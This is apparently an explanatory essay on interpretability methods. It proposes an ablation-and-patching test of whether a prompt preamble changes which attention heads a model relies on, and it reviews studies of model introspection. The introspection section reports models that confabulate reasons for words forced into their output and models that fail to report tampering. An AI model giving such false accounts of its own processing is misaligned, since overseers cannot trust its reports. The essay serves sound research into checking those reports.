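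*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence of an operation that can be moved between prompts. When the researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list and asked, for example, which item was a fruit, certain heads attended to the fruit. They saved these heads' queries, the vectors that determine where the heads attend, and inserted them into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list. The model then chose the fruit in the new list 86% of the time. The two lists shared no items, so it couldn't have copied the answer from the source prompt.

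The same heads also worked when the question was about people's professions (84%) but almost never when it was about rhyme (4%). They worked poorly when the question came before the list. In that case, the model can check each item as it reads the list and store the result with the item, so less filtering remains for a later query. Testing only that order might have suggested that the model had no transferable filtering operation.

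Sen Sharma and colleagues also chose their heads differently from Quirke. They searched for a group of heads whose queries changed the answer when moved to another prompt, then tested that group on new examples. Quirke chose heads by how much ablating them hurt performance, then moved their outputs. The two results are therefore compatible. Heads that a task needs often can't transfer it to another prompt, and searching for transfer from the start may find different components.

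Quirke's own search outside the ablation ranking found only a weak candidate. A few directions in another Qwen head's output were related to picking from an ordered set of numbers, letters or dates. Adding the corresponding change at layer 18 raised the source answer by up to 0.222 nats, and larger additions had larger effects. But the top answer never changed on ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided, and same-answer controls could move about as much.

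### How far the negative result reaches

Quirke reports transfer tests of the heads chosen by ablation for only six of the 15 combinations of five computational tasks and three models. For some of the others, the screening found no suitable heads. For example, ablating five heads chosen for dates in Qwen also severely damaged performance on other tasks. The prompts were simple and built by hand, with 25 items for each task, so small differences between patches and controls may be due to chance. We also can't generalize from these results to larger models or longer reasoning.

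As a further check, Quirke trained a small two-layer model from scratch with three random seeds, and a transferable state appeared in only one of the three runs. The other two might have learned the task without forming such a state, or they might have formed one that the test missed. The test's sensitivity is therefore uncertain, and a negative result is hard to interpret even in a model made for the purpose.

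The heads may have failed because the model stores the choice of operation in an MLP, in a direction of the residual stream that many components write to, or across more than five heads. Ablating one head at a time would tend to miss the last case, since other heads can act as backups.

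## How to test whether a prompt changes a model's computation

Suppose a developer adds "You are a careful mathematician." to a prompt that already contains worked examples, and the model's accuracy barely changes. The model may find its answers the same way as before, or it may now rely on different components. The test proposed below could help tell which. It combines published methods but is not an established procedure, and any results not attributed to a named study are invented.

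The test needs an open-weight model because the researcher has to read and change the activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a good choice, since Davidson and colleagues have already identified heads in it that convey a task from examples.

Each prompt contains ten examples of an invented operation, such as "6 # 3: 10", and ends with a new pair of numbers. The model has to infer that # means adding the two numbers and then adding 1. The researcher writes different examples for each question, so the results don't depend on one unusual set. The right answer never appears among the examples, so the model can't get it by copying. A pilot run on separate questions should confirm that accuracy is not close to 0% or 100%.

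### Comparison prompts

Comparing the preamble only with no preamble would be misleading, because any added text makes the prompt longer. It moves the examples to later positions and gives every head more tokens to attend to. Other texts help separate these effects from those of the preamble's meaning:

| Text before the examples | Example | What it suggests if the preamble has a different effect |
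|---|---|---|
| None | | Adding this text matters, perhaps only because of its length |
| Neutral text of equal length | "The kettle is on the shelf." | The content matters, not just the length |
| The same words shuffled | "Careful a mathematician are you." | The order of the words matters |
| One word changed | "You are a careful musician." | The profession matters |
| Paraphrase | "You are a mathematician who takes great care." | The exact wording matters |

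The neutral text needs the same number of tokens as the preamble, not just the same number of words. The researcher should also check the full input that reaches the model. Some chat templates insert a default system prompt when the user doesn't supply one, so a run with "no preamble" may still include text such as "You are a helpful assistant."

A preamble that shares tokens with the task can change an induction head's attention even if the preamble's meaning has no effect on the model. Suppose the preamble is "Remember: check every step." and the examples also contain colons. At the final colon, an induction head might attend to "check" as well as to the answers in the examples. The simplest precaution is to use texts that share no tokens with the task and contain no repeated tokens of their own. Shuffling the preamble doesn't remove the problem, because it keeps the repeated token and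 changes only what follows it.

A shuffled preamble may keep much of its meaning, since a word like "mathematician" can have similar associations anywhere in a sentence. Kulumba and colleagues' French trigger usually still worked when its words were reordered. If the shuffled and original preambles have the same effect, that effect doesn't depend on word order, but it may still depend on which words are present.

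The researcher needs several versions of each type of text, perhaps eight, because Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could vary fourfold between prompts for the same task. Changing one word resembles what Poonia and Jain did with personas that differed by a single token. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like this to find relevant components, and a wider range of prompts to confirm an explanation.

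### Choosing the heads in advance

The researcher chooses one set of induction heads and one set of function-vector heads before looking at the test questions. Yin and Steinhardt's cutoff, the top 2% of heads on each score, would give 20 heads per set in Llama-3.1-8B. As in their study, the researcher must choose the function-vector heads using different tasks from the one in the test.

Half of the prompts used to choose function-vector heads should include the preamble. If the researcher chose the heads that matter most on prompts without it, those heads would probably matter less under almost any other prompt, so the test would tend to show a fall in reliance on them whatever the preamble contained.

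### Behaviour, activations and attention

The researcher first measures accuracy and the margin after each text. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. It can show a change in confidence even when the answers stay the same.

The next step is to compare the residual stream at the last position, layer by layer. Nearly any two texts produce different vectors, so the question is whether the preamble and the neutral text differ by more than two paraphrases do. For each text, the researcher averages the vectors over all the questions. Let $B_\ell$ be the average squared distance in layer $\ell$ between a version of the preamble and a neutral text, $W_\ell^P$ the same quantity for two versions of the preamble, and $W_\ell^N$ for two neutral texts. The squared distance between the centres of the two groups is then approximately

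$$G_\ell = B_\ell - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_\ell^P + W_\ell^N\right)$$

Suppose that $B_\ell$ is 13, $W_\ell^P$ is 4 and $W_\ell^N$ is 14. Then $G_\ell$ is only 4, the same as the typical squared distance between two paraphrases. Comparing only $B_\ell$ with $W_\ell^P$ would make the preamble's effect seem large, because a neutral text is much further from the preamble than a paraphrase is, but the neutral texts differ even more from each other.

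This calculation keeps any vector that the preamble adds to every question, whereas the centring in Usama and Chang's measure can remove it. To see how large $G_\ell$ could be by chance, the researcher can pool the eight preambles and eight neutral texts, split them at random into two groups of eight, and recalculate $G_\ell$, repeating this many times. A value of $G_\ell$ well above the range of these recalculated values would show that the activations respond to something about the preamble beyond its length, but not that the answer depends on the difference in activations.

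The researcher then places repeated random tokens after each text and measures the prefix-matching scores of the chosen induction heads. If the average falls from 0.60 to 0.55 after both the preamble and the neutral text, the added tokens are probably just taking some of the attention. Measuring attention from the final colon to the example answers in the real task also helps, because heads may behave differently on meaningful text.

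### Ablation under each prompt

To measure how much the model relies on each set of heads, the researcher excludes heads that also rank highly for the other role, then ablates each set after every type of text. Olsson and colleagues note that the effects of individual heads don't simply add up, so it is better to ablate each set as a group.

Mean ablation needs a separate average for each text. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* explains that the same replacement value can remove different amounts of information on different prompts. Suppose a component's activation is 3 when the answer is odd and 1 when it is even. Replacing both values with their average, 2, removes the distinction. If a preamble raises the values to 4 and 2, replacing both with 2 makes every answer look even.

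The paper puts such interventions on a common scale. If a component has the activation $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on a matching prompt with the other kind of answer, the dose from replacing $a$ with $v$ is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. In the example, the dose is 0 for every question without the preamble, but with the preamble it is −1 for odd answers and 1 for even ones. A difference between the two ablations could therefore come from the replacement value rather than from how much the model relies on the component.

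The preamble might also make the model more robust to damage of any kind. The usual control, ablating the same number of random heads, as in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), is weak here because random heads may matter less in general. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) handles a similar problem by matching random activation changes by how much they disturb the model's output rather than by their size. Here, the researcher could look for control heads whose ablation harms the prediction of ordinary text as much as ablating the function-vector heads does.

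The results might look like this:

| Text before the examples | Accuracy of the intact model | Function-vector heads ablated | Fall | Control heads ablated | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Neutral text | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Preamble | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

The change in reliance is the difference between the falls with and without the preamble:

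$$(0.80 - 0.50) - (0.82 - 0.76) = 0.30 - 0.06 = 0.24$$

The mathematician preamble raises accuracy by only 0.02, but it reduces the model's dependence on these heads by 80%, from 0.30 to 0.06. Neutral text reduces the dependence by only 0.02, so most of the change doesn't come from the added length. If neutral text had also reduced it to 0.06, mentioning a mathematician would have been irrelevant. The control heads matter equally under all three conditions, so the preamble doesn't seem to make the model more robust in general.

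The researcher repeats the calculation for the induction heads. If the model depends on these heads more with the preamble than without it, they may have taken over some of the computation from other components. If it doesn't, the researcher still doesn't know which components took it over.

### When accuracy misrepresents reliance

Accuracy depends only on whether the right answer has the highest logit, so the same reduction in its margin over the next-highest logit can lower accuracy by very different amounts. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 logit. If ablating the heads lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.50, the average margin has fallen from 0.84 logits to zero. If the preamble had raised accuracy to 0.99, the average margin would be 2.33 logits, and losing the same 0.84 logits would lower accuracy only to 0.93. Accuracy would fall by 0.06 instead of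 0.30, even though the heads contributed as much to the margin in both cases.

This is a ceiling effect, and intact accuracies of 0.80 and 0.82 make it unlikely here. But the preamble could also spread the margins out more. With a standard deviation of 4 logits, an accuracy of 0.82 corresponds to an average margin of 3.66. Lowering that margin by 0.84 logits would reduce accuracy to 0.76, as in the table. The researcher should report the fall in the average margin as well as the fall in accuracy. If ablation lowers the average margin by 0.84 logits without the preamble and by only 0.2 with it, neither effect can explain the whole change.

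Other components can compensate for ablated heads, which also affects how to interpret the result. Suppose that the heads directly contribute 1.5 logits to the margin under both prompts, but ablating them reduces it by 1.2 without the preamble and by 0.3 with it. By the definition in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later components make up 0.3 logits without the preamble and 1.2 with it. The model depends less on the heads when the preamble is present, although their direct contribution is the same. The amount made up can also be negative, which means that the later components' response to the ablation lowers the margin further.

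*The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether the original component or the one that compensates is responsible for the output in such cases. The answer may depend on the purpose of the test. Someone monitoring the heads needs to know what they normally contribute, while someone ablating them to disable a behaviour needs to know whether other components would replace them.

### Patching between prompts

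Ablation can show that the preamble makes the model less dependent on certain heads, but not how it does so. Patching may locate the cause. Accuracy is almost the same after the preamble and the neutral text, so the researcher looks instead at how much the ablation hurts:

1. Run a question with the preamble and save the residual stream.
2. Run the same question with a neutral text of equal length. Measure accuracy with and without the function-vector heads.
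3. Repeat step 2, but insert the saved vectors at one layer and one group of positions, such as the answers in the examples.
4. Check whether ablating the heads now reduces accuracy by less.

The inserted vectors must come from a layer before the ablated heads. Vectors from later layers may already contain the heads' output, so inserting them could undo the ablation.

Suppose that inserting the vectors at the examples' answers in layer 10 reduces the fall from 0.28 to 0.08. The preamble's effect on how the model represents the examples would then be enough to cause most of the change. Inserting vectors from the neutral run into the preamble run would test whether that effect is also necessary. The researcher should also patch between paraphrases and insert a prompt's own vectors back into its run, to check whether the procedure itself affects the result.

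Path patching lets an inserted activation affect only one later component. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that, unlike ordinary patching, it can show whether a component A affects the output C only through a component B, or affects C directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Here, path patching could show whether the preamble acts on the function-vector heads or on the components that use their output.

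### How certain the result is

Every question appears in all conditions, so the researcher can calculate the change in reliance for each one. Let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For question $i$,

$$d_i = \left(y_i^{\text{none}} - y_i^{\text{none, ablated}}\right) - \left(y_i^{\text{preamble}} - y_i^{\text{preamble, ablated}}\right)$$

and the average of $d_i$ in the example is 0.24. If the four outcomes were independent, 400 questions would give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.32. With 25 questions, the interval would run from −0.10 to 0.58, so the data would be compatible with no change at all. Results for the same question tend to agree across conditions, which usually makes the true interval narrower.

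Running 400 questions with eight wordings of the preamble gives 3,200 results, but they are not independent because they share questions and wordings. A claim about one exact wording requires many questions, while a claim about preambles of this kind also requires many wordings, and this test has only eight. To account for variation in both questions and wordings, the researcher can repeatedly draw random samples of each and recalculate the result to get a confidence interval. Even a narrow interval would apply only to the model tested.

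The researcher has to test whether the effect of ablation with the preamble differs from the effect without it. Finding a statistically significant effect only without the preamble isn't enough, because the two effects could be nearly equal, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below.

Testing many components creates false positives. If the preamble did nothing, testing each of the 1,024 heads at the 5% level would still produce about 51 apparent changes. The researcher should therefore name one main comparison in advance, such as the change in reliance on function-vector heads between the neutral text and the preamble, and correct the other tests for multiple comparisons. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) corrects some of its later experiments with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share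 of false positives among the positive findings. Its earlier transfer tests of attention heads still lack a full set of intervals and corrections.

### What each result would support

| Result, compared with neutral text | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy changes | The preamble's content affects the answers | Which components cause the effect |
| Residual-stream vectors differ by more than those of paraphrases | The activations respond to the content | Whether the answers depend on the difference |
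| Prefix-matching scores change | The heads attend differently to repeated tokens | Whether the task depends on these heads |
| Ablation causes a smaller fall in both accuracy and margin | The model relies less on these heads | What replaces them, and whether it does so only after ablation |
| Patching reproduces the smaller fall | The inserted activations are enough to cause the change | Whether there are other routes |

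If reliance doesn't seem to change, the researcher needs evidence that the test could have detected a change. One check is to replace the examples with a written instruction. Davidson and colleagues found that the top heads for prompts with examples have much smaller effects when the prompt gives an instruction instead, so the test should show that the model relies on them much less. Another check is to compare two halves of the paraphrases, which should show little or no change. Quirke likewise counts some failures as negative evidence only if the experiment passes checks set in advance, such as whether the model answers enough questions correctly before the intervention.

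A result that is not statistically significant may just be imprecise. Ferrara therefore uses equivalence tests, which show how large an effect could be. Suppose the smallest change worth knowing about is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.01. With the same standard errors as before, the 90% interval for 400 questions would run from −0.06 to 0.08, which rules out a change of 0.10. For 25 questions, it would run from −0.27 to 0.29, which is too wide to rule out a change of that size.

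Even a precise null result covers only the heads tested. The preamble may change how much the model relies on MLPs or other heads. It may also make the model rely more on the tested heads for some questions and less for others, leaving the average unchanged, so the researcher should look at individual values of $d_i$. And it may change what the heads' outputs contain without changing how much the answer depends on them.

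### Why not ask the model?

Asking the model whether the preamble changed how it found the answer is much easier than testing for a change, but less reliable. The model has processed the question only with the preamble, so it has nothing to compare. It could plausibly generate a claim that it checked each step, because a careful mathematician would say that.

A model's self-reports can closely follow cues in its context. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes models that report feeling better after using a tool whose description implies that it will have that effect.

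*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tests whether a model's self-reports can reflect its activations. To create a vector for a word, the researchers recorded a Claude model's activations on a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. They told the model that they might inject a "thought", added the vector to its residual stream, and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and identified the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

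Some reports therefore depend on what happens inside the model. But the success rate was low even though the researchers had told the model what to look for. When they asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injection.

Another of these experiments shows that a model's report can depend on its activations and still give a false explanation. The researchers forced Claude to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally called the word an accident. When they also injected the vector for "bread" into its activations before the answer, it often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it.

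A preamble is only text, so the distinction between an unusual prompt and an injected vector matters here. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used prompts to push four open-weight models towards a concept without changing their activations directly. The models often reported an injection, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh et al. conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual. The researchers couldn't run this test on the Claude models, whose activations are not available outside Anthropic.

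*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) objects that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and does not merely translate it into an answer. This disagreement matters little for a test of reliance, because noticing something unusual doesn't identify the components that an answer depends on. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

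Results from open-weight models are mixed. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which fully explained its apparent ability to detect them. Anthropic had checked for this bias with unrelated questions and found none. But when the injection was in an early layer, Llama could identify which of ten sentences had received it with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen-32B can detect injections that affected only an earlier turn of the conversation.

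Ferrara tested eight open-weight models and found no ability to report interventions. The probability that a trial with an intervention got a higher detection score than one without was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A linear probe on the activations detected the interventions with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so these two models' activations contained information that their answers did not convey.

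The very precise figure of 0.5007 comes mainly from repeated tests of two models, one of which, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer every time. A constant answer always scores exactly 0.5, whatever the model's activations contain. Qwen's confidence in its answer did differ between the two kinds of trial, with a score of 0.647, so a better way of asking might recover more information.

Models can also respond to a disturbance without describing it correctly. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) put a strange word into the output of 19 models while they were writing an answer. The change made the text that followed less predictable to every model, but almost none reported tampering. Those that mentioned the word attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the question.

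### Testing a model without access to its activations

Researchers with only chat or API access to a model can still compare its answers after the preamble, paraphrases of it, and neutral texts. They can also alter the examples. If shuffling the answers in the examples reduces accuracy from 0.80 to 0.30 without the preamble, but only from 0.82 to 0.75 with it, the model's answers depend less on the examples when the preamble is present. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this kind of visible influence as a substitute for evidence about internal computation.

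Varying the prompt and comparing outputs shows which parts of the prompt matter, but not which components of the model do. The model could rely on different heads for two prompts that give identical results in every such experiment. Finding those heads, or checking whether other heads would compensate for their loss, requires access to the activations.
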